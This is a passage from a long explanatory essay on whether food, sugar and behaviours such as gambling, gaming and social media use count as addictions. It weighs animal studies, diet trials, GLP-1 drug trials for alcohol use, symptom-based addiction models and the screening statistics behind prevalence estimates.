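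*Sugar addiction* (Westwater, Fletcher and Ziauddeen, 2016) accepts these results but argues that the feeding schedule caused them. Rats that could drink sugar all day consumed about as much in total as rats with limited access, but did not develop the symptoms. If sugar acted like a drug, the same dose should have had a similar effect. Rats with unlimited access to cocaine, by contrast, do binge.

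Sugar's addiction-like effects in rats also appear to come from intermittent exposure to a pleasant taste, not from what sugar does once it is in the body. Rats showed a similar withdrawal syndrome after eight days of intermittent access to saccharin, which has no calories. In other experiments, dopamine still rose each time rats drank sugar, even though researchers drained it from their stomachs before much could be absorbed.

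The rat experiments have other limitations. Many used rats that had already shown a liking for sugar, so they can't establish how common the response is. Few measured how hard a rat would work for sugar as each portion required more effort, which is a standard test with drugs. The rats also did not get fat, because they ate less chow to make up for the sugar.

Fletcher doubts that the rats' feeding schedule resembles human life, since most people in rich countries can eat whenever they like. But dieters who skip breakfast and lunch and then eat sweets at night follow a quite similar schedule, so the rats may be a reasonable model of how dieting leads to bingeing. Supporters can add that intermittent use matters for drugs too, since incentive sensitization depends on it.

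The criticism applies less well to richer food. In 2010 Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny gave rats nearly unlimited access to foods such as bacon, sausage and cheesecake. The rats became obese, their brains' reward systems grew less sensitive, and they kept eating even when a light signaled an electric shock. This is the best animal evidence that continuous access to palatable food can produce something like compulsion. It supports a claim about rich mixtures of nutrients more than one about sugar alone. Bacon and cheesecake are appealing mainly because of their fat, salt and sugar, whether or not they were made in a factory.

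### Lustig's defense of sugar addiction

Robert Lustig, a pediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, still thinks sugar is mainly to blame. He replies to several objections in *The battle over “food addiction”* (Lustig, 2025), where he also admits to being biased. He belongs to a group campaigning for official recognition of food addiction.

One objection is that food cannot be addictive because people need it. Lustig answers that the body requires certain amino acids, fatty acids, vitamins and minerals, none of them addictive, and has no need for added sugar. This rebuts the objection, which was weak to begin with. Lustig also claims that sugar is an additive and not a food at all, because fructose, which makes up half of it, does not provide fuel for the body. But elsewhere in the same article he calls fructose an energy source. Calling sugar an additive also doesn't show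 that it is addictive, since cinnamon is an unnecessary additive too and is not addictive.

Another objection is that people are addicted to eating, not to food. Lustig says this distinction determines who is to blame: the industry for food addiction, the consumer for eating addiction. But an industry may also be to blame for a behavioral addiction. Gambling disorder is one, and a casino can design a slot machine that encourages people to keep playing. Lustig proposes that both sides could agree on "food additive addiction", with caffeine as an example. Caffeine does cause dependence, and a group of European scientists who reject food addiction accept it as a possible exception, but it doesn't explain addiction-like eating of cookies and ice cream.

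Food addiction overlaps with binge eating, but Lustig argues that the two need different treatments, because people with food addiction have to avoid particular foods, while most eating disorder clinics don't forbid any. If trials confirmed that they need different treatments, that would be a real difference between the two conditions.

Lustig also cites a tax that raised the price of soda in Mexico by 10%. Purchases fell by 7.6%, which Lustig takes as a sign of a biochemical drive to keep drinking. But in rich countries the same increase typically reduces cigarette purchases by only about 4%, so by this measure soda drinkers respond to price more than smokers do. People also keep buying many things they are not addicted to when prices rise.

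Lustig concedes that sugar does not cause classic tolerance and withdrawal, and that it is not yet clear whether people become dependent on it or merely used to it. Avena is more confident. *How do ultra-processed foods hook our brain?* (2026) describes a new review, co-written by Avena, of more than two decades of research. The review concludes that foods high in refined sugar and saturated fat may cause changes resembling addiction.

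### What people eat when researchers provide the food

The strongest experiments in this field did not try to measure addiction. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted.

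Participants ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg during their two weeks on it and lost 0.9 kg during their two weeks on the other diet. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, but they ate them faster. The solid foods in those meals also had more calories per gram, because the researchers had matched the diets overall partly by adding fiber to the drinks. Either difference could explain much of the extra eating without addiction.

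Later trials suggest that the effect depends on which ultra-processed foods people get. In late 2024, Hall presented interim results from a second inpatient study, in which most of the excess disappeared when the ultra-processed diet had fewer calories per gram and fewer rich mixtures of fat, sugar and salt.

In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London delivered food to the homes of 55 adults for eight weeks on an ultraprocessed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one. Both diets met official British dietary advice. People lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed diet (2.1% of body weight against 1.1%). They also reported a greater improvement in controlling their cravings on that diet. This is weak evidence against the idea of withdrawal, because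 cravings in the first few days could have faded before the researchers measured them.

In a 2025 trial at Virginia Tech, 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate no more overall at a breakfast buffet after two weeks on a diet with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food than after two weeks on a diet with none. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but the trial was so small that another is needed to confirm this difference.

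None of these trials shows that anyone was addicted. The people in Hall's ward could not buy other food, so the trial did not test whether they could resist it. When their diet changed, they ate less and lost weight without being told to.

The trials show that what companies sell affects how much people eat. Hall's participants were not recruited for poor self-control, yet on the processed diet their intake rose by roughly a fifth of an adult's daily needs. The order of the diets was random, so the increase cannot be explained by the kind of people who choose to buy ready meals. A manufacturer that makes food softer or richer in calories could therefore raise sales without making it taste better, and customers may not notice that they are eating more. The food in the trial was free and unadvertised, so the trial did not measure how companies influence people through price or advertising.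 It also does not show that companies intended the effect, and the later trials suggest that they could avoid much of it while still selling processed food.

It is easier to prove that foods influence how much people eat on average than that they harmed a particular person. Ong describes Bryce Martinez, a Pennsylvania teenager who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16 and sued 11 food companies for engineering addictive products. The judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence that their products had directly caused his illnesses.

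### The applications and the evidence they need

Supporters have applied to both diagnostic manuals, and neither has accepted food addiction. The World Health Organization's advisers turned down the 2021 application because they feared it would cause "confusion and inappropriate use in clinical practice and public policies". According to Thompson, who runs a commercial program based on abstinence, they also thought that there was too little research on treatment and that existing diagnoses already covered the symptoms.

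The applicants tried again in 2025, under the name "ultra-processed food use disorder". While the application was under review, Thompson asked followers to post supportive comments on the organization's website and hoped for 500, though these would show enthusiasm rather than add evidence. Jen Unwin, one of the applicants, told Christophers in *Why Ultra-Processed Food Addiction Needs Medical Recognition* that Gearhardt was leading a separate application to the American Psychiatric Association. Unwin believed it had been submitted but had heard of no decision. Lustig expected both organizations to add the diagnosis "soon". A few months later, in the editorial *Ultra-processed food addiction*, Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota (2025) hoped it would happen "eventually". In May 2026 Vasiliu wrote that there were still no formal diagnostic criteria.

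The two organizations need to know whether clinicians can reliably identify a group of people whom existing diagnoses miss, and whether doing so helps those people. They don't need proof that food acts like a drug. Researchers could interview people who score positive for food addiction, exclude those whose symptoms come from dieting or a known eating disorder, and follow the rest for several years. If this group did worse than similar people who scored negative, doctors would learn something new from the diagnosis.

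Whether food addiction belongs among substance use disorders is a separate question, best tested by varying the food. Researchers could give people who score positive for food addiction two equally filling diets with the same calories, one with the suspected combination of ingredients and one without, and measure craving, loss of control and intake. Worse symptoms on the diet with those ingredients would favor food addiction, while symptoms that persisted on both diets would make eating addiction look more likely.

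Treatment trials matter most to patients because the wrong advice could hurt them. Supporters report encouraging results from abstinence programs. In one that Vasiliu cites, 72% of 267 participants kept off more than 5% of their weight over six years, but there was no randomized comparison group. Thompson and colleagues, who favor abstinence for some patients, describe a fictional patient, loosely based on real cases, who had recovered from bulimia but relapsed after giving up sugar and flour. They point out that abstinence clinics treat people who did not succeed with moderation, while eating disorder clinics treat people harmed by abstinence, so clinicians on both sides see patients who confirm their existing views.

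A randomized trial could assign binge eaters to either abstain from trigger foods or follow an equally intensive program that teaches them to eat those foods in moderation. It would include people who score positive for food addiction and people who don't. If abstinence worked better only for those who scored positive, the score would be a reason to treat them differently. If both groups did equally well on either program, a diagnosis of food addiction would add little to the one they already have.

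## What appetite drugs reveal about shared reward mechanisms

Semaglutide and similar medicines have led many people to eat less, and some of them also drink less alcohol. *The evidence suggesting GLP-1s can curb drug and alcohol cravings* (Brangham, 2026) described the medicines as "proving effective at curbing people's desire for drugs and alcohol". If one medicine reduces both eating and drinking, food and alcohol may share a mechanism in the brain, and supporters of the food addiction concept can cite this as evidence that food is addictive.

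### GLP-1 in the gut and the brain

GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) is a hormone that the small intestine releases when food arrives, especially glucose and fat. It prompts the pancreas to produce insulin, slows the emptying of the stomach and helps people feel full. The brain also makes GLP-1, including in areas involved in reward. GLP-1 drugs activate the hormone's receptors. US regulators approved the first, exenatide, for diabetes in 2005. They approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021.

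*GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews animal evidence that these drugs act on the brain's reward system. Researchers who gave rats fluorescent semaglutide found the drug in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in animals that drank alcohol. In male mice, semaglutide reduced the rise in dopamine that alcohol normally causes.

Some older diabetes medicines raise the body's own GLP-1 instead. They did not reduce drinking in rodents, and US veterans who took them reported no greater fall in drinking than veterans who took neither kind of medicine. This suggests that the effect on drinking needs stronger stimulation than the body's own hormone provides, so it may reveal little about how a normal meal affects the desire to drink.

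### The inference step by step

The argument from these drugs to food addiction has five steps:

- GLP-1 drugs reduce eating.
- They also reduce drinking in people who are addicted to alcohol.
- They do both by weakening the same reward mechanism.
- That mechanism is what makes alcohol addictive.
- Food acts on the same mechanism, so food can be addictive.

The drugs' effect on eating is well established, and the evidence on drinking is promising. The argument's claims about mechanism are much less well supported, and its conclusion would not follow even if they were true.

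### Trials with alcohol

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 108 adults in Copenhagen who had obesity and alcohol use disorder and wanted treatment. The alcohol use disorder was severe in 85% of them. For 26 weeks, half received weekly injections of semaglutide and the other half received weekly injections of salt water. The researchers also offered everyone up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. A heavy drinking day meant at least 60 g of pure alcohol for men and 48 g for women.

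| Outcome | Semaglutide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of days with heavy drinking | −41.1 percentage points | −26.4 percentage points |
| Change in alcohol consumed per 30 days | −1,550 g | −1,026 g |
| Change in a blood marker of drinking | −0.24 µmol/L | 0.00 µmol/L |
| Change in body weight | −11.2 kg | −2.2 kg |
| Participants who reported nausea | 57% | 7% |
| Participants who left before the end | 6 of 54 | 14 of 54 |

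Heavy drinking days fell to about 5 a month with semaglutide and about 9 with placebo. After adjustment for the groups' starting levels, the difference was 13.7 percentage points (d = 0.57), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 22.0. Only 88 people completed the trial, but the analysis included all 108 and estimated the missing results. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) gives the fall with semaglutide as 41.1%, but that figure is in percentage points. Relative to the starting level, heavy drinking days fell by about 72% with semaglutide and 46% with placebo.

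The placebo group reported drinking nearly half as much alcohol as before, but the marker in their blood did not change. They may have exaggerated their improvement or already cut down before the first blood test. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group, so the difference between the groups was probably real.

Klausen and colleagues estimate that doctors would need to treat 4.3 people with semaglutide for one more person to have a large reduction in drinking risk, compared with 7 or more for approved medicines. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 30, so the trial can't show that semaglutide works better than those medicines.

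A smaller trial in Colorado, which gave 50 adults semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks, had mixed results. According to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026), the drug failed on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, which was how strongly participants craved alcohol when exposed to alcohol cues in the laboratory. It also failed to reduce average drinks per day. It did reduce heavy drinking days, and craving as measured by a questionnaire about daily life. Some of these results may be due to chance, but the fall in heavy drinking agrees with the Copenhagen result.

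Two earlier trials also had different results. Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking days overall in 127 patients, only 58 of whom completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. It appeared to help the 30 who were obese, so the Copenhagen team then recruited only people with obesity. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide to people who were not seeking treatment. Those who received the drug drank less than the placebo group when offered alcohol in a laboratory.

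Surveys suggest that the effect may be common, but they are weaker evidence. In *Patient-Reported Changes in Alcohol Use Following GLP-1 Initiation*, Uscher-Pines, Huskamp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,009 US adults, 368 of whom had taken a GLP-1 drug. Gray (2026) reported in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* that nearly half of those who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months. These are people's own accounts, and someone who starts a weight-loss drug may also decide to drink less to avoid the calories.

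### Nicotine, stimulants and opioids

If the drugs weakened a mechanism common to all addictions, they should also help smokers. In the largest smoking trial, 255 people received counseling and varenicline, a standard medicine for quitting, and about half also received the GLP-1 drug dulaglutide. *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that 43% of the dulaglutide group and 41% of the placebo group were not smoking at week 24, and 32% of both groups were not smoking at week 52. Woo and colleagues report that participants on dulaglutide cut their drinking by 29%, significantly more than those on placebo. The drug therefore seems to have affected drinking but not smoking in the same group of people. One possible reason is that varenicline had already helped most of the smokers a medicine could help.

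A trial of 84 smokers who had prediabetes or were overweight was more encouraging. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1RAs) as treatment for nicotine cessation* reports that more of them had quit after six weeks when they took exenatide along with nicotine replacement. A literature search up to November 2025 in *GLP-1 agonists for smoking cessation and post-cessation weight management* found only these two randomized trials that met its criteria. In the Copenhagen trial, semaglutide had no detectable effect on smoking, but only 31 participants smoked.

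For stimulants and opioids, most of the evidence comes from rodents. *A rapid review of the effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Leach, Marziali and colleagues, 2026) found 14 animal studies and only four in people. All five animal studies of cocaine reported less cocaine seeking after short-term treatment. In the one human trial of a stimulant, 13 cocaine users received a single dose of exenatide shortly before they could give themselves cocaine, and they took and craved as much of it as they did after a placebo. One dose is a weak test, however, compared with the alcohol trials, which lasted weeks or months.

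Leach and colleagues also describe a study in which opioid users with a GLP-1 prescription had a 40% lower rate of overdose. People who obtain such prescriptions may also have better medical care, so only a trial can show whether the drug was responsible. As of 2025, nobody had run such a controlled trial in outpatients with opioid addiction, according to *Efficacy of the GLP-1 receptor agonist, semaglutide*, the plan for a 200-person trial. A $13 million addiction trial in the Pittsburgh area was still being prepared in November 2026, according to Webster's *‘Groundbreaking,’ $13M trial studies GLP-1 drug for Allegheny County’s fight against addiction* (2026).

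Results from large observational studies conflict on how general the effect is. Science Media Centre Spain's *A small clinical trial shows that semaglutide reduces the number of heavy* (2026) cites a study of more than 600,000 US veterans with diabetes, in which those on GLP-1 drugs were less likely to develop disorders involving alcohol, cannabis, cocaine, nicotine or opioids. But Woo and colleagues describe a genetic study in which variants that mimic the drugs' action were linked to less problem drinking and had almost no association with tobacco, cannabis or opioid problems. The genetic study avoids one important source of bias in the veterans' records, which is that doctors chose which patients received the drugs.

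### Other reasons people might drink less

The drugs could reduce drinking without weakening the reward from alcohol, most obviously by causing nausea. Klausen and colleagues think this unlikely, because the nausea was mostly temporary and the effect on drinking lasted throughout the trial. But feeling sick after a glass of wine can put someone off wine long after the sickness passes, and 24% of the semaglutide group reported an aversion to food, compared with 2% of the placebo group. The researchers did not measure how severe the nausea was, so they could not check whether the people who felt sickest drank least.

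Illness could also explain some results in animal experiments. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor activation in the ventral tegmental area attenuates cocaine seeking* points out that earlier mouse studies used at least 3 µg of a GLP-1 drug per kilogram of body weight, although 0.25 µg can make rats ill. Lower doses reduced cocaine seeking in rats without apparent illness, so nausea can't explain every effect in rats, but it may contribute in people.

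**Fullness** might also explain why people on these drugs drink less, since alcohol contains calories and the drugs slow stomach emptying. The Copenhagen trial did not record how many calories people consumed. If drinks were too filling, people on semaglutide might have switched from beer to spirits, but their preferences changed in much the same way as the placebo group's. Monkeys on semaglutide drank less alcohol but as much water as before. Fullness is also unlikely to explain why the drugs make rats seek less cocaine.

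**Weight loss** correlated with larger reductions in heavy drinking in the semaglutide group (rank correlation 0.40) but not in the placebo group. This does not show that losing weight caused people to drink less, because someone who responds strongly to the drug, or feels very sick on it, would probably eat less and drink less alcohol. Drinking less also cuts calories, but too few to explain most of the weight loss. The semaglutide group cut its alcohol intake by about 470 g a month more than the placebo group. At 7 calories per gram, that is about 110 calories a day, or at most 2 to 3 kg of body fat over 26 weeks, while the groups' weight loss differed by 9 kg. In the Colorado trial, heavy drinking fell even though the groups' weight changes did not differ significantly.

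A **general loss of motivation** would be a more worrying explanation, because a drug that dampens dopamine might make everything less attractive. The evidence so far is mostly against it. In the Copenhagen trial, people on semaglutide reported slightly more improvement in psychological health than people on placebo, and the smokers on semaglutide kept smoking. But more of the semaglutide group reported fatigue (32% against 19%), and these findings can't rule out a mild loss of interest in work or hobbies.

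Finally, **patients may guess what they are taking**. In the Copenhagen trial, participants wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they would not hear the click of the semaglutide pen. But they could still notice nausea and weight loss, or their absence. Five of the 14 people who left the placebo group did so because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. In Colorado, people on placebo were significantly better than people on semaglutide at guessing their treatment. The blood marker makes false reporting less likely to explain the Copenhagen result, but people who believe they are taking an effective drug may really drink less. A trial could reduce this problem by comparing semaglutide with another medicine that causes similar nausea and weight loss.

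### Brain scans under a GLP-1 drug

The exenatide trial included functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Patients on exenatide had weaker responses to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum and septum, which are both involved in reward. This is the most direct human evidence in these trials that a GLP-1 drug can weaken the brain's response to a cue, but the drug did not reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole. In the Colorado trial, heavy drinking fell, but craving in response to alcohol cues did not change significantly. The two trials used different drugs and measures, but neither showed a weaker response to cues followed by less drinking, as the reward explanation predicts. Functional MRI also does not measure dopamine, so the scans can't confirm that the dopamine changes found in rodents occur in people.

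### Why a shared circuit does not settle the dispute

Both supporters and sceptics of food addiction would expect semaglutide to reduce eating and drinking if it weakens a shared reward circuit. Supporters think ice cream and alcohol can both take control of that circuit. A sceptic would say that the circuit may have evolved to make animals seek food and that alcohol may also act on it, so a drug that weakens it would reduce ordinary appetite as well as addiction. The Copenhagen result fits both views equally well. One drug can treat two different conditions, as aspirin does with headaches and arthritis.

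Responding to a GLP-1 drug is also a poor test for addiction. These drugs reduce appetite in people with no sign of food addiction, and one of them, dulaglutide, did not help smokers quit even though nicotine is addictive.

Some evidence suggests that the circuits for food and drug reward are partly separate. *The potential role of GLP-1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* describes rodents in which a GLP-1 drug reduced cocaine seeking but not sucrose seeking or food intake. This weakens the case for inferring food addiction from drug addiction, but it does not refute food addiction, since the two could depend on different circuits.

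A more useful trial would compare semaglutide with a treatment that reduces hunger equally well through a different mechanism, in people who score positive for food addiction. If only semaglutide stopped them from losing control over eating, hunger would be a less likely explanation for their symptoms.

### The same food with a weaker pull

In Hall's hospital experiment, the same people ate more when the food changed. The Copenhagen trial did not change the food on sale in the city, and the researchers gave no nutritional advice. People on semaglutide, which changes the body's signals, still lost 9 kg more than people on placebo. How strongly a food attracts someone therefore depends on the state of that person's body as well as on the recipe, even when the food is designed to be as tempting as possible.

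This does not excuse the manufacturers. Most of their customers do not take appetite drugs, and a harm can be large even if a medicine counteracts it. The weight figures also do not show exactly why people ate less. Cake may have become less tempting, or people may have wanted it as much as before but felt full sooner. Some people on semaglutide lost little or no weight.

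## When does a behavior count as an addiction?

Researchers who study gambling, games, social media and pornography identify addiction mainly by symptoms, because there is no drug whose effects could explain the problem behavior, and neither dopamine release nor the response to a medicine can show whether someone is addicted. The number of addicts they find depends heavily on which symptoms they count and how many they require.

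### Six components

The British psychologist Mark Griffiths popularized the most influential list. He holds that any behavior with all six of these components is an addiction.

| Component | Meaning | Example with social media |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts, feelings and behavior | Thinking about the app all through class |
| Mood modification | It gives the person a buzz or an escape | Scrolling to forget an argument |
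| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Needing two hours where twenty minutes was once enough |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when unable to do it | Becoming irritable without a phone |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with other people, with other activities or within the person | Failing an exam after nights online |
| Relapse | The person returns to the old pattern after a period of control | Deleting the app and reinstalling it within a week |

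The list omits impaired control. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, treats it as one possible form of conflict, because he thinks some people are addicted without it. His example is a workaholic who plans long days carefully, loves the job and keeps working happily while a marriage breaks down. Griffiths admits that such people have never tried to work less, so nobody knows whether they could, and he suggests that they may lack prudence more than control. If addiction requires impaired control, they are addicts only if they would fail to cut down if they tried.

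Joël Billieux, a psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and his colleagues think that, under the model, almost any absorbing activity can count as an addiction. In 2015 they asked whether researchers were "overpathologizing" everyday life, or treating ordinary behavior as illness. Researchers often take criteria written for drugs, reword them for a new activity and then find people who meet them. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* lists work, exercise, compulsive buying and cyberchondria (anxious searching for health information) among the proposed addictions.

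A novelist finishing a book might think about little else, write for longer each week, use writing to escape her worries and feel restless on days off. She might quarrel with her husband about it, promise to stop working at night and soon start again. She would then have all six components, yet she may look back on those months as the best of her life. The model has no threshold for how serious the conflict must be.

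Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, including Billieux, tested the objection on 2,761 students in Spain, whose average age was nearly 15 (*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, 2025). They used the two most popular questionnaires for problematic social media use. On both, the answers fitted two groups of symptoms better than one. The first group (mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict) was associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. The second (salience and tolerance) was associated with less of all three, and with higher self-esteem and life satisfaction. A questionnaire that adds all six symptoms into one score may therefore count enthusiasm as a sign of illness.

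This is good evidence against a single total score, but it does not show that the other four components measure addiction. One item asks whether people use social media to forget personal problems, and depressed teenagers may score higher on it because they have more problems. Participants also answered the survey only once, so the results cannot show whether the symptoms came before the distress.

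### Addicted to friends

According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined the term "internet addiction disorder" in 1995 as satire, posting mock diagnostic criteria to a psychology bulletin board. Psychologists later turned the joke into an experiment. In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues reworded 37 items from published social media scales to be about spending time with friends in person. One item became "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends".

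Researchers gave a questionnaire about addiction to friends to 807 people, recruited mainly through British universities, and scored it by a rule that many social media studies use. Anyone who scored at or above the midpoint of the scale, "neither agree nor disagree", on more than half the items counted as an addict. By this rule, 69% of participants counted as addicted to their friends. When the researchers required the midpoint or higher on every item, the figure fell to 0.62%, or five people.

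The parody also passed the usual tests of a scale's quality. People who took it again four weeks later gave similar answers (r = 0.72 to 0.86), and high scorers took more risks with their health. Researchers cite results like these to support real addiction scales, but a scale that measured sociability would produce them too.

Griffiths could fairly reply that his model requires all six components, while the rule that produced the 69% required only a majority of items and counted people with no opinion. The parody also cannot show that nobody is addicted to social media, since a questionnaire can label too many people as addicts even when some people are addicted.

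One response is to tighten the definition. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* describes a version that requires lasting behavior and serious impairment or distress. It also rules out four kinds of case:

- another disorder explains the behavior;
- the person willingly chooses it;
- it is intense but causes no impairment or distress;
- it is a way of coping with something else.

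This would rule out addiction for the novelist and nearly all the people who like their friends, but it may exclude too much. Many people drink heavily to cope with grief or loneliness, and doctors still regard them as addicted. Excluding willing choices also means taking a side in the dispute over the brain disease model, because on Heyman's account every addiction consists of voluntary choices.

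### Screening for a rare disorder

Even a good questionnaire can overestimate how common a rare disorder is. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who score positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who score negative. Suppose both are 90%, and 2% of a population of 10,000 has the disorder.

| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
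| Scores positive | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Scores negative | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

In this population, 11.6% of people score positive, nearly six times the true prevalence. Of the 1,160 positive scores, 980, or about 84%, are false. The questionnaire misclassifies only a small share of people, but most positive scores are false because there are 49 healthy people for every ill one.

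In a clinic where half of the patients have the disorder, 90% of the positive scores would be correct. A questionnaire can therefore help a doctor decide whom to interview but badly mislead someone surveying a school. A stricter threshold would reduce the problem in the school but would miss more real cases. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 70%, 2.4% of the population would score positive, and about three in five of those who did would have the disorder.

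Researchers cannot properly calculate these figures for social media addiction because they would need to compare questionnaire scores with an accepted diagnosis, and none exists.

### Why gambling was the first

American psychiatrists recognized pathological gambling as a disorder of impulse control in 1980, in the third edition of the DSM. In DSM-5 they renamed it gambling disorder and moved it to the chapter on addictions. The American Psychiatric Association gave two main reasons for the move: gambling activates brain reward systems that drugs also activate, and some of its symptoms resemble those of substance use disorders. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* describes the change as the likely start of a major shift in how the field defines addiction.

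Gambling's resemblance to drug addiction in its symptoms is a better reason to call it an addiction than its effect on the brain's reward systems, because ordinary pleasures activate those systems too. A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four of nine criteria. Several match the criteria for drug addiction, such as needing to bet more for the same excitement, becoming restless when cutting down and repeatedly failing to stop. Others are particular to gambling, such as returning to win back losses and relying on other people for money.

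Gambling also leaves clearer evidence of harm than most other behaviors proposed as addictions. A family can count the missing savings, and losing can lead to more gambling because the gambler wants to win the money back. Five hours spent on a video game cause no comparable financial loss, and whether they harmed the player depends on what else the player would have done.

### The dispute over gaming disorder

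Under ICD-11, a person with gaming disorder has poor control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities and keeps playing despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. This definition does not require tolerance or withdrawal, so it avoids part of Billieux's objection to the six components.

While the World Health Organization was preparing its diagnosis of gaming disorder, the game researcher Espen Aarseth and other scholars published an open letter against it. They argued that the research was of low quality, that the criteria were based too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that researchers did not agree on how to recognize the disorder. They feared that a premature diagnosis would feed a moral panic and stigmatize millions of healthy players. Clinicians and public health researchers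 who supported the diagnosis replied that patients were already seeking help after gaming had disrupted their schooling, work or family life, and that a diagnosis would help them get treatment.

Both sides could be right, because a small group of patients may need a diagnosis even if many surveys exaggerate the group's size. The supporters' argument is strongest for people a clinician has interviewed and weakest for people who have only filled in a questionnaire.

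How long the problems last matters too. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* followed 4,121 adults in Ontario for five years and asked them each year whether overinvolvement in any of six activities, including video games, had caused significant problems. Most of those who reported a problem did so in only one year. The study relied on a single question for each activity, so many of these problems may have been mild. In Singapore, by contrast, Douglas Gentile and colleagues reported in 2011 that 84% of the schoolchildren who scored as pathological gamers still did two years later. The two studies covered different age groups and measured the problem differently, so they do not show how long a clinically diagnosed gaming disorder usually lasts.

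*Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review covering gaming, eating, sex, buying, work and exercise, reports that the field lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to measure how stable these problems are or how much they impair people. If the problems proved short-lived, that would not by itself rule out addiction, since cocaine addiction often ends within a few years too. But it would be a reason not to tell a teenager that the condition is chronic.

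### Social media: addiction or habit?

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature* (excerpted in Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?*, 2026), Dar Meshi, who studies the psychology of technology use at Michigan State University, explained why social media addiction is still not a diagnosis. To recognize an addictive disorder, the American Psychiatric Association needs evidence that the behavior causes real harm and has an underlying biological process. The benefits of the label must also outweigh drawbacks such as stigma. In 2013 the association treated social media as part of internet addiction, which did not meet these standards.

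Meshi accepts that some people have serious problems, and case reports link excessive use to lost jobs, damaged relationships and academic failure. But most of the research, including Meshi's own, is correlational, and researchers disagree about where problematic use begins. A diagnosis would give clinicians common criteria, but a premature one could lead to unnecessary medication. Meshi wants the association to examine the evidence now, partly because juries have begun to decide the matter, as one in Los Angeles did in March 2026. In *Dar Meshi publishes Nature commentary on social media addiction*, Dippel quotes Meshi's warning that people without "the necessary clinical expertise" will settle major questions if the association doesn't provide guidance.

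Some psychiatrists think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. Anna Lembke, who directs addiction medicine at Stanford University's medical school, calls social media "the drugification of human connection" and warns that it can be deeply addictive, especially for the young (Dean, 2026, *Addiction specialist*). Clinicians who agree might not need a new diagnosis. *Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026) points out that social media addiction could fit an existing ICD-11 category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors", although estimates of how many people are affected vary widely.

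The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think most heavy users of social media have a habit rather than an addiction. A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off more or less automatically, as when someone sits down on a train and opens Instagram without deciding to. The person may not crave it or feel distress without it. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), they surveyed American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

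The study also found that users whom the researchers prompted to think of their Instagram use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports Anderson and Wood's suggestion that frequent talk of addiction in the media may explain why so many people apply the word to themselves. If they are right, this coverage makes it harder for people to change. Habits also call for different practical advice than addictions. A person can weaken a habit by turning off notifications or moving the app, which takes less willpower than resisting a craving.

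These results apply less well to the heaviest users. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* that participants averaged about ten and a half hours a week on Instagram, or an hour and a half a day. The results may not hold for a teenager who watches videos for five hours a day. Two percent of the 121.4 million American users would be about 2.4 million people, though Anderson and Wood think media stories about addiction may have inflated even that share.

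A habit can also be harmful without being an addiction. Brookings (2026) describes a field experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. When they paid people to use social media less for a while, participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. When they let people limit their own future use, many did, and their use fell. People without self-control problems would gain little from such limits. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

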